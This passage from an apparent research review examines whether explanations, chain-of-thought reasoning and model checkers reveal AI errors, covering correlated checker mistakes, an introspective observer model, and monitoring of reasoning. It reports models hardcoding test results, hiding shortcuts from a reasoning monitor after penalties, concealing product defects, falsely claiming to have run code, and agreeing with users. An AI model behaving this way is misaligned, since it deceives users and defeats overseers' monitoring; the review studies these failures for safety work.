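Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly in 500 of 1,000 runs when the prompt gives the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 runs when it doesn't. Then p11 is 0.5, p01 is 0.4 and R is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Sex must have influenced at least 100 of the 500 correct answers. If the reasoning uses the patient's sex in only 10 of them, the articulation rate is 0.02 and the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. If it does so in 100 or more, the score is 1.

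The score can be too generous, because R is only a minimum for how often a piece of information influenced the answer. In an example from the paper, a model always relies on a laboratory value when it has one, and is then always right. Without the value, it uses other evidence and is right half the time. R is 0.5, although the value influenced every answer in the runs that included it, so a model that mentioned the value only half the time would get a perfect score.

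A perfect score is therefore weak evidence of good reporting, and a model could also get one by claiming that every fact influenced it. A low score is more informative, but it describes the whole set of answers and doesn't show which ones the fact influenced, since an answer can also change by chance from one run to the next.

Bürger and colleagues calculate the score only when the fact raises the chance of the answer by more than 8 percentage points. To show that the reasoning was necessary, they also require p10 to be below 0.01, which means the model almost never gives the answer without reasoning.

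### Patient sex in a medical diagnosis

The clearest failures came from a set of real patient records. The model chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about each patient, such as age, sex, medication and laboratory results. Another language model read the reasoning and judged whether each fact had played an active part in it, beyond being repeated at the start. The judge agreed with human labels about 93% to 95% of the time in a check on three of the datasets.

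With Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning. A note about whether the patient might be taking thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never presented either fact as an influence, so both scores were close to zero. These percentages are averages over only the patients for whom the fact made a measurable difference, so they don't apply to all the model's diagnoses.

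On a second medical task, with 48 possible conditions, the model's reasoning also under-reported the influence of age and sex. In a third task, the model guessed an athlete's Olympic sport from facts such as height and country. Its reasoning seemed to under-report the influence of the host city, but the result was not statistically significant.

The model might have taken the patient's sex into account only at the end, after reasoning about everything else, which would be Level 1. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut it off where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt while keeping the reasoning and its internal numbers fixed. If sex acted only at the end, adding it should have had nearly its full effect.

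It had about 7% of its full effect, and the note about thyroxine had about 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the reasoning, which puts these failures at Level 2 or higher. This test covered one of the ten conditions and only 13 or 14 patients for each fact, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that necessary reasoning always reveals what influenced it.

Nobody knows why the reasoning left these facts out. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a fact might slightly bias many steps, or that the model might reason about it internally without writing it down. A more ordinary possibility is that the model uses some facts without comment. For example, normal laboratory values may differ between men and women, and a model, like a doctor, could choose a range based on the patient's sex without saying so. The omission would be harmless if the range was right,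 but if it was wrong, someone checking the reasoning would not see where the error came from.

### How far the result reaches

Bürger and colleagues tested four open models from two families, the largest with 31 billion weights. Even these tests took about 5,000 GPU hours, because each score requires thousands of runs. Explanations from larger commercial models might mention more of what influences their answers, as the trend with size in Siegel and colleagues' tests suggests, or they might mention less if the models need less written reasoning.

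The researchers also used only harmless tasks as a stand-in for the misbehaviour that people most want to detect. A model diagnosing thyroid disease has no obvious reason to hide the influence of the patient's sex. The results therefore show that reasoning can omit an influence without any intention to deceive, but not how often a model would omit evidence of something it had reason to conceal.

The defence of necessary reasoning may still hold at Level 3.m. Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues' own experiments, in which observers detected nearly everything, were very likely at that level. Bürger and colleagues hypothesise that a model's reasoning about a fact will become visible if the model has to devote enough consecutive steps to that fact. They have not tested this, and they exclude models that training has pushed to hide their reasoning, models that can closely control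 what they write, and models that reason in illegible text.

If the hypothesis is right, cheating will be easier for an observer to detect when it takes more planning. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. It might reason at length about the problem, fail to find a solution, and write the expected test results into the program instead. This takes almost no planning, so the reasoning might not mention it, even though the model needed the reasoning to get that far. A complicated way of cheating would require many steps of planning, so an observer would have a better chance of seeing it.

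## Whether the explainer and the model make the same mistakes

A check's value depends on how often it fails on the cases the model gets wrong. The check's overall accuracy doesn't show this. A comparator that confuses the same two sparrow species as the classifier will accept the classifier's wrong label, no matter how many other birds it can tell apart.

### How shared mistakes weaken a check

False agreement occurs when a model and its checker accept the same false claim, so that nothing is flagged. Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often this happens with a formula that follows from the definition of correlation:

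false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the share of false claims that the model accepts, and p₂ is the share that the checker accepts. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is zero if the errors are unrelated and positive if they tend to accept the same false claims. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

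Take the earlier example of a model that accepts 5% of false claims and a checker that accepts 10%. If their errors are unrelated, the second term is zero and they both accept the same 0.5% of false claims, so the checker misses a tenth of the model's mistakes. If the correlation ρ is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.218 × 0.3, or about 2 percentage points. They then both accept the same 2.46% of false claims, and the checker misses about 49% of the model's mistakes. If ρ is about 0.69, the highest possible with these error rates, the checker misses all of them.

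The table shows the share of this model's mistakes that different checkers would miss.

| False claims the checker accepts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 23% | 49% | 75% |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 34% | 53% |
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 20% | 33% |

A checker can therefore improve by making fewer mistakes or by making different mistakes from the model's. The formula leaves out false alarms, though. A checker that rejected every claim would never wrongly agree with the model, but it would be useless.

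The model and the checker can make correlated errors even when they share no parts or training data, because some claims are hard for everyone. Suppose that 20 of 100 false claims are hard, and that each of two models accepts a random 10 of the hard ones and none of the others. They will accept about five of the same claims, so each misses about half of the other's mistakes. The correlation between their errors is 0.44, all of it from the difficulty of the claims.

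### Two models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement among 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights. Pairs of models judged the same true and false claims from five datasets. The researchers obtained each model's verdict both by asking whether the claim was true and measuring how strongly the model favoured "Yes", and by training a probe to recognise true claims from the model's internal numbers. Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons, in which case probes could be more independent checkers than the models' answers.

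Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for a "Yes" so that the models' answers accepted as many claims as the probes did. Pairs of models then both answered "Yes" to 13.3% of the false claims, compared with 9.1% for the probes. Before this adjustment, the models' figure was 30.2%, which made the probes look far better, largely because the models said "Yes" too readily. The formula splits these figures into two parts, shown here as percentages of false claims.

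| | Answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected by chance | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| False agreement | 13.3 | 9.1 |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes shared fewer mistakes because they made fewer, and their errors were about as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims, while the answers came from models with no training for the task. Even so, disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

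Using models from different families helped little. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the families of two models are a poor guide to how many mistakes they share.

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without labels by asking two models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. The method detects those 6 shared mistakes. It misses the other 4 if both models reject the true claim, because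 without labels this looks the same as agreeing on the truth.

On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false. Contradictions alone could prove only that at least 2% to 11% was false. The method also works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones people would most want as checkers.

### Models judging each other's answers

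A fixed list of claims may understate the problem, as Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge, because in practice a checker usually judges something that a model wrote. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker would help if the first model kept trying until the checker accepted a solution:

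gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and the checker accepts 54 of the 60 right solutions and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 66 accepted solutions are right, or 82%, a gain of 22 points over the model's original 60%. If the checker accepts 28 of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to about 6 points.

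Gains were largest when the checker came from a different family, smaller when it came from the same one, and smallest when a model checked its own work. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or by models in the same family. The difference in tasks may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that family matters little. None of the models wrote the fixed claims, so there is no particular reason for a model to accept them. A wrong solution reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it, and other models in the same family may well share them.

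Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why self-checking adds so little: some models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model would mostly repeat the first. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3, an older family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity directly instead of relying on family. Their score compares how often two models give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

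similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each get 90% of four-choice questions right would give the same answer to about 81% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 95%, their similarity is about 0.73. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model got 41%. Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble good judges,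 but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, and question difficulty did not seem to be the main reason. If this trend has continued, newer models could be better checkers and still make many of the same mistakes as each other. But these models are now old, and Goel and colleagues note that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

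The most direct evidence on images comes from Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged whether its own answers were right. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. To find out whether the models were lenient in general or especially toward their own mistakes, the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for other models' mistakes, after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. A model that accepted half of the others' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

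When the models answered the question again without seeing their first answer, they still repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. A narrower test worked somewhat better. The model had to name the smallest visible difference between its answer and an alternative, then look for that feature in a fresh session that did not mention either answer. It then withdrew its approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted, but also from 12.1% of the right ones. For the sparrows, the model would have to describe the crown stripe without being asked which species the bird is.

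### How far PCNN's comparator depends on its classifier

PCNN's comparator is closely tied to the classifier it corrects. The classifier supplies the comparator's initial feature layers, its hardest training pairs and the ten species it considers. Multiplying the two networks' scores works best if they provide independent evidence, but PCNN's designers concede that the networks are not strictly independent.

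The restriction to ten species matters least. The right species is almost always on the list, so the restriction makes only about a tenth of the classifier's mistakes impossible for the comparator to correct.

The shared feature layers are a more serious concern. In *AdvisingNets*, an early version of the PCNN paper, Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023) kept those layers fixed while training the rest of the comparator. It judged 87.56% of the test cases correctly, compared with 90.20% when training could change the layers. In a later test, they put a small trainable network on top of the fixed layers and used it to re-rank the species. Only 83.76% of the final answers were right, fewer than the classifier's own 85.83%. When training could change the layers too, the figure rose to 87.31%. The comparator's features therefore had to become different from the classifier's before it could improve the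 answers.

The early comparator's features seem to have changed a lot in retraining. A nearest-neighbour vote got 85.46% of the birds right with the classifier's original features, but only 31.01% with the retrained ones. Later layers had taken over much of the task of telling species apart. The two networks may still make the same mistakes, though, because some pairs of birds may be hard for both to distinguish.

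The comparator's quality also depends on the classifier's. Nguyen and colleagues built comparators from three classifiers of car photographs, which had accuracies of 82.99%, 86.17% and 89.73%. The comparators' judgements were right 88.73%, 89.85% and 91.92% of the time, respectively. If a comparator has to start from the classifier's own features, a weak classifier, which most needs checking, gets a weaker checker.

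The comparator also helps other classifiers, which is the best evidence that it does more than repeat its own classifier's predictions. Nguyen and colleagues paired it with five classifiers that were not used in its training, and the table gives their accuracy on birds in percent. The "comparator only" column again leaves out the classifier's confidence scores.

| Classifier | Alone | Comparator only | Both scores multiplied |
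|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 60.22 | 84.38 | 83.60 |
| ResNet-34 | 62.81 | 84.74 | 83.83 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | 62.98 | 84.52 | 83.62 |
| Vision transformer | 82.40 | 87.66 | 88.45 |
| NTS-Net | 87.04 | 87.94 | 87.14 |

The three weak classifiers gained more than 20 points, but this is weak evidence about whether their mistakes were independent of the comparator's, because the comparator came from a much more accurate network. Like the probes, the comparator probably helped mainly by making fewer mistakes.

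The vision transformer is more informative. Multiplying its scores by the comparator's gave better results than either network alone, so each must have avoided some of the other's mistakes. The combination beat the comparator alone by 0.8 points. Doing the same with the classifier that the comparator was built from added 0.7 points (88.42% compared with 87.73%). These similar gains don't suggest that the comparator's own classifier adds less than one it wasn't built from, but accuracy gains are only a rough guide to how many mistakes two networks share.

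### Measuring the overlap

The share of the classifier's wrong labels that the comparator accepts would settle whether the two make the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues show examples of these shared mistakes and report the comparator's average score for them, but not how often they occur. Nobody seems to have published this share for PCNN or a similar system.

In the early results, on 4,794 bird photographs, the classifier was wrong 14.17% of the time, and the comparator misjudged 9.37% of the classifier's labels. Those misjudgements were a mix, in unknown proportion, of right labels that the comparator rejected and wrong labels that it accepted. The comparator could therefore have missed anywhere between zero and two-thirds of the classifier's mistakes.

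The comparator's performance on easy cases can't fill this gap. When Nguyen and colleagues paired bird photographs at random, the final version accepted only 0.71% of the pairs as the same species. But a classifier confuses birds that look alike, and the published examples suggest that the comparator does too. In one, it accepts a Swainson's warbler and a Carolina wren, both small brownish birds, as a match. Some apparent mistakes may also be labeling errors, since the researchers found identical car photographs with different labels.

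Gorbett and colleagues studied language models judging written claims, so applying the false-agreement formula to an explainer is an inference. The algebra holds for any two yes-or-no judgements, but the correlation could be quite different for image networks. The formula can be applied here to the wrong species that the classifier finds most likely for each photograph, which it chooses 14.17% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the comparator accepts that species for 10% of the photographs. It would then miss 10% of the classifier's mistakes if its errors were unrelated to the classifier's, 32% if the correlation ρ were 0.3, and 47% if ρ were 0.5.

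Designers of such systems could report the real figure without running a new experiment. They already have the labels, the classifier's answers and the comparator's scores, so they only need to count how many wrong labels the comparator accepts and how many right ones it rejects. Telling a lenient comparator from one that shares its classifier's mistakes would take a little more work. Designers could give the comparator wrong labels from several classifiers and see whether it accepts its own classifier's mistakes more often than the others', as Jin and colleagues did with language models.

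## What shared weights and training do to an explanation

PCNN's comparator started from its classifier's layers and diverged from them in training. When a language model explains its own answer, the same weights produce both, so the explainer cannot diverge from the model. Sharing weights may make the explanation a very poor check, because models tend to accept their own mistakes, but it may also give the explainer information that an outside explainer lacks, such as whether the model would have answered differently if the user had not stated an opinion.

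### An observer in the same weights

An assistant's answers about its own conduct are unreliable, partly because its training rarely rewards accurate reports about itself. In one example, the language model Qwen3.6-27B falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* instead directs such questions to an observer, which shares the assistant's weights and describes the assistant in the third person. The observer reads the conversation, but the assistant never reads the observer's answers, so they can't influence what the assistant writes next.

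The observer's training has two stages:

1. It learns from questions and answers that another model wrote. Some ask what the assistant will do with a prompt, and the correct answers come from five replies that the assistant really gave. Others concern a hidden trait. For example, the researchers tell the assistant to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to describe the trait without seeing that instruction.
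2. It practises reasoning before it answers. It predicts how the assistant would respond to an edited prompt, or picks the true description of a future reply from several plausible ones. The researchers run the assistant to find the right answer, and the reward depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

During both stages, the researchers also train the assistant to keep responding as it did before.

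They then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour that its training had not covered, such as cheating on coding tasks and claiming to be human. In one case, a user describes someone who did not tip when picking up food and says this person was in the wrong. The assistant agrees. The observer has to say whether the assistant would have answered differently without the user's opinion. The correct answer is yes, because the assistant took the opposite view in 14 of 15 trials with neutral wording.

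The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the checker gives a random conversation with misbehaviour a higher suspicion score than a random one without, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect checker gets 1. The table gives each checker's average over the five tests when it answers without reasoning first.

| Checker | Same weights as the assistant? | Mean AUROC |
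|---|---|---|
| Observer | Yes | 0.907 |
| Assistant, trained on similar data to report on itself | Yes | 0.877 |
| Assistant, trained to be honest in general | Yes | 0.864 |
| Larger outside model (GLM-5.3) reading the transcript | No | 0.828 |
| Assistant, asked directly with no extra training | Yes | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | No | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | No | 0.647 |

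The last two models are also larger than the assistant, and the researchers take their low scores as evidence that access to the assistant's weights helps. It probably does, but this comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Both models did worse than GLM-5.3, which had no training for the task, so part of the gap may come from the models themselves or from how the training affected them. The observer leads GLM-5.3 by a smaller margin, 0.079.

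That lead nearly vanishes when the checkers reason before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scoring 0.822. The researchers suspect that the answer format is the cause. Without reasoning, they read off the exact probability that the checker gives to "yes", but after reasoning the checker has to write down a percentage, which is less precise. This may well be right, although the same change barely lowered GLM-5.3's score. Reasoning may have helped GLM-5.3 enough to offset the less precise format.

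A checker with an AUROC of 0.9 can also raise many false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. For one test, the researchers looked for cases where the assistant changed its answer to a science question because the user had mentioned a harmful purpose. They found 73 such lies and 3,983 honest answers, then tested the observer on equal numbers of each. On the full set, a checker that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 15% of honest answers would flag about 58 lies and 597 honest answers, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

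Training the observer also made the assistant easier for other methods to check. When asked the same questions directly, the retrained assistant reached an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776 before the training and close to the observer's 0.899 on the new conversations. GLM-5.3's score rose only from 0.828 to 0.848. Most methods improved on some tests and got worse on others, including the one on cheating in code. The assistant may have picked up the observer's skill at reporting, its behaviour may have become easier to recognise, or its internal numbers may have become easier to decode. The experiments don't separate these causes, though GLM-5.3's small gain is some evidence against the assistant's behaviour having become easier to recognise. The observer's training changed the assistant even though the observer's answers were kept out of the assistant's context.

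### Access or independence

Most of the observer's test questions are about the assistant rather than the world. In the science test, an answer counts as a lie if it differs from the one the assistant gives when the question mentions no harmful purpose, regardless of whether it matches the answer key. If the assistant wrongly believes that a certain solvent is safe and says so, a perfect observer will report that the assistant was truthful. The user still has the wrong answer, and an observer with the same weights probably has the same false belief.

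Shared weights therefore help show whether flattery or pressure changed an answer, because the evidence may exist only inside the model. An outside checker can't see what changed the answer unless the transcript shows it. But to find out whether the answer is true, a user still needs an independent check, such as a reference book. The researchers recommend using the observer in addition to outside monitoring.

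It is also unclear how much the observer introspects, if at all. It may instead have learned what this assistant tends to do, which an outside model could in principle learn too. The researchers acknowledge this and mention earlier work in which models trained to predict themselves did not always have an advantage over other models.

A more serious worry is that the assistant's faults could spread to the observer. If training teaches the assistant to hide cheating, it also changes the weights the observer uses, because the two roles share them. The observer is still rewarded for accuracy, but the researchers didn't test models with hidden aims, so nobody knows whether it would stay accurate. They advise developers not to use the observer's reports as a training signal for the assistant, since this could teach the assistant to evade it. The study was also limited to one model and scored only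 fixed-choice answers. Its conversations had no written reasoning, so the observer hasn't yet been compared with a monitor that reads a chain of thought.

### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

The observer learned from answers about the original assistant. If training changes the assistant, those answers go out of date, and the observer might still describe the original. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model.

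They put cues into prompts, such as "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question, and trained the model to say how its answer would change without the cue. To write the correct explanations, they ran the original model with and without each cue. Training then minimised a sum of two parts:

total error = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The second part keeps the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones, and λ sets how much this matters.

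Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training data records that removing the hint changes the answer from A to B. During training the model's behaviour changes slightly, and it now answers B either way. If it had only learned to imitate the data, it would still output that the answer changes from A to B, whereas a model that describes its current behaviour would output that the answer stays B.

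On new questions, the trained model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than the behaviour it had learned to describe. Where the two differed, the explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on how the prompt framed a story, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they set λ to zero, the model's behaviour drifted further and the effect reversed.

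They also looked for the coupling inside the model by copying internal numbers from one run into another. Copying tended to change the explanation in the same places where it changed the answer, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained with λ at zero. This is evidence that the explanation reuses some of the computation behind the answer, which is the kind of access Sarkar doubts language models have.

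The coupling could be useful because developers keep training models for other purposes. Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer made-up nonsense questions without giving it explanations for them. It then correctly described the effect of the hint for 90.5% of those questions, while a version not trained on them predicted the effects no better than chance. When further training on empathetic conversations changed how the model responded to hints, its explanations adjusted too. A model might therefore report some side effects of its training without anyone writing new explanations for it.

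The conditions for coupling are less clear. When Guo and colleagues added random errors to the training explanations, coupling appeared if at least 70% of them matched the model's current behaviour. At 60%, the explanations became inaccurate altogether. But explanations from a Llama model also produced coupling, even though they agreed with Qwen's for only 53% of the questions at the start. Accuracy fell from 88% to 69%, but the model still described itself better than it described Llama, so the 70% threshold can't be a general rule. Guo and colleagues report that a test of different learning rates did not fit their account either.

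Their tasks are also narrow, as they point out. Each model trained on one type of cue, and each question named the cue. "Would your answer change without the hint?" is much easier to answer than "Why did you answer A?", because someone has already identified the possible cause.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Guo and colleagues rewarded explanations for being accurate. Training can also reward or penalize explanations for what they mention. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) had already tested the effect of making a monitor of the reasoning part of the reward. In October 2026, Google described a case in which such a monitor became part of the reward by accident.

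*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts are ways to score well in training without doing the task properly, such as writing the expected test results into a program. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts, or by no longer mentioning them, which lets it keep the higher scores.

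Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often the reasoning used related terms, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and that shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs of them did. There would then be 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to about 46. A developer who counted words in the reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. The model would still have mentioned about 80 shortcuts, down from 89, so its reasoning must also have used fewer of those words when it did mention one.

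In a similar run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although this is only one comparison, and the affected run was small and not part of any released model. Penalising certain words makes reasoning without them more likely to survive training, so the result doesn't require any intention to deceive. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

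### Training the reasoning to be informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that avoiding pressure on a model's reasoning isn't enough to keep it useful to a monitor. Ordinary training shapes the reasoning to help produce good answers, but nothing in that training preserves the information a monitor needs. They propose a separate stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the output.

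For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. The reward compares how likely an output is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average after all of them:

reward = log P(output given its own reasoning) − log(average P(output given each reasoning))

Suppose a program was produced after the first of two pieces of reasoning, and its probability is 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.47. (The full version also divides by the length of the output.) If the program were equally likely after either, the reward would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the program. Training gives no extra reward to pieces of reasoning that already score in the top quarter, so it concentrates on the less informative ones.

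A private code like L2X's would earn this reward too, so Anwar and colleagues add a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given piece of reasoning. If "I will write a general solution" used to lead to general programs, the model is penalized when the same words lead to something else. The training uses no examples labelled as misbehaviour. It also uses no monitor, so there is no particular monitor for the model to learn to evade.

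They tried this on two models whose reasoning had become misleading. One had learned to cheat on programming tests while a monitor read its reasoning. The other, a customer-support model, had learned from documents to conceal product defects and to expect a monitor. The table shows the results in percent. The last row is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed, so it is approximate.

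| | Coding, before | Coding, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with misbehaviour | 86.3 | 26.6 | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| Share of these that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 | 39.5 | 93.1 |
| Cases with misbehaviour that the monitor missed | 85 | 17 | 34 | 2 |

These improvements are large, but much of the change in the coding model came from it cheating less. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating, missed cases would have fallen from 85% to 26%. Anwar and colleagues found both "revelation", in which the model keeps its behaviour and exposes it, and "replacement", in which it switches to different reasoning and behaviour. Replacement is welcome when the new behaviour is better, as it was here, but it differs from getting a model to report what it was already doing.

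Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% of the coding model's cheating but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other programs, compared with 3.9% for the full method. Longer reasoning does not explain the gain, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating when a version was trained simply to write more.

The method also partly repaired reasoning that had lost information when GPT-OSS-120B was trained to be brief. A judge model scored how complete and readable the reasoning was. On hard science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24%.

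Even models with undamaged reasoning became easier to monitor. On three collections of harmful requests, another model read part of the reasoning and predicted whether the reply would be safe. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose by 5 to 11 points, although the reasoning had become slightly shorter.

More predictable reasoning is not necessarily more faithful. Anwar and colleagues found that the gains largely remained after they removed statements of the final answer, which are the simplest way to make reasoning informative. The coding model gives better evidence of faithfulness. Before training, it often described a general solution and then wrote a program with the test results built in. After training, its description matched the program more often. On the harmful requests, however, training did not measurably increase the reasoning's influence on the reply. On a set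 of moral questions with a cue in the prompt, the share of reasoning with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but that difference could be due to chance, and the reasoning had also become about twice as long.

Anwar and colleagues have not shown that the gains last. Further training for accuracy or brevity might undo them, and a penalty like the one in Google's run might do so faster. They leave open how well the method would work on a model that adapts to avoid detection, and they have not extended it to agents that take many steps, where generating and scoring alternatives takes much more computation.

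The method also cannot guarantee that a model will disclose its reasoning when it has a reason not to. According to Anwar and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet.

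## Whether people catch more of the model's errors

The monitors in those experiments were other models, but designers of explanations usually hope to help people. In most studies of whether explanations do help people, a participant sees a photograph, the system's answer and an explanation, then accepts or rejects the answer.

A single accuracy figure may not show whether an explanation helped people catch errors. If half of the model's answers are wrong, someone who accepts every answer scores 50% and catches no errors, while someone who rejects every answer catches all of them and also scores 50%. Studies therefore need to report the share of right answers that people accept separately from the share of wrong answers that they reject. If an explanation only makes people more suspicious, they will reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

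### A large test of patch matching

In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tested the explanations of two classifiers they had designed, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, on lay people. Both classifiers label a photograph by matching its patches with training images. They analysed the judgements of 354 people on ImageNet photographs and 355 on birds, with about 60 people for each type of explanation. Each person judged 30 answers from a pool in which half the answers were wrong.

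One group saw only the answer and confidence of an ordinary ResNet-50. The other groups also saw up to five neighbours that had supported the answer, from a kNN classifier, EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr. For EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, some people saw the neighbours with the matching patches marked and others saw them unmarked. Everyone in the bird study first saw six sample pictures of the predicted species. The table gives the results for birds in percent. The whole numbers are calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate.

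| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 89.9 | 41.2 | 65.5 |
| kNN neighbours | 96 | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| EMD-Corr, patches hidden | 93 | 35 | 64.1 |
| EMD-Corr, patches marked | 84.9 | 50 | 67.6 |
| CHM-Corr, patches hidden | 93 | 39 | 65.7 |
| CHM-Corr, patches marked | 86.0 | 53.5 | 69.7 |

People who saw kNN neighbours caught a third of the errors, fewer than people who saw no explanation. These neighbours resemble the photograph as a whole, so they tend to look convincing even when the label is wrong. In one example, kNN and CHM-Corr both mislabelled a bird as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the kNN neighbours accepted the label, but all three who saw CHM-Corr's marked patches rejected it.

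People caught about half of the errors when the patches were marked. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some marks fell on background or uninformative patches, which made people doubt the answer. If so, the explanation helped by exposing a weakness in the method.

On ImageNet, by contrast, people with no explanation were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for kNN and 77% to 79% for the other groups. Most people can recognise the everyday objects in ImageNet unaided, so neighbours helped less and could still mislead them. When the systems labelled a tow truck as a cab, everyone without an explanation rejected the label, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's neighbours accepted it. The groups judged different photographs and answers, which may account for part of the gap.

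Nguyen and colleagues also report that people and AI together can do better than either alone. The AI's answers stand if they are above a confidence threshold, and a person accepts or rejects the rest. On ImageNet, this raised average accuracy from 85.83% for the AI alone to 87.94%. But the gain was nearly the same with ResNet-50, which gave no explanations (2.52 points), as with CHM-Corr, which did (2.53 points), so it seems to come from dividing the work rather than from the explanations. On birds, the average gain was 0.02 points. These accuracy figures also count rejecting a wrong label as a success, even though the photograph still has no correct label.

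### Pictures of rival species

In the later PCNN study, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether people judge a label better when they also see pictures of rival species. Sixty volunteers from their university each judged 30 of the system's answers about birds. One group saw five pictures of the predicted species, while the other saw one picture of each of the five most likely species. The results are in percent.

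| | Five pictures of the predicted species | One picture of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90.99 | 79.78 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 22.28 | 49.31 |
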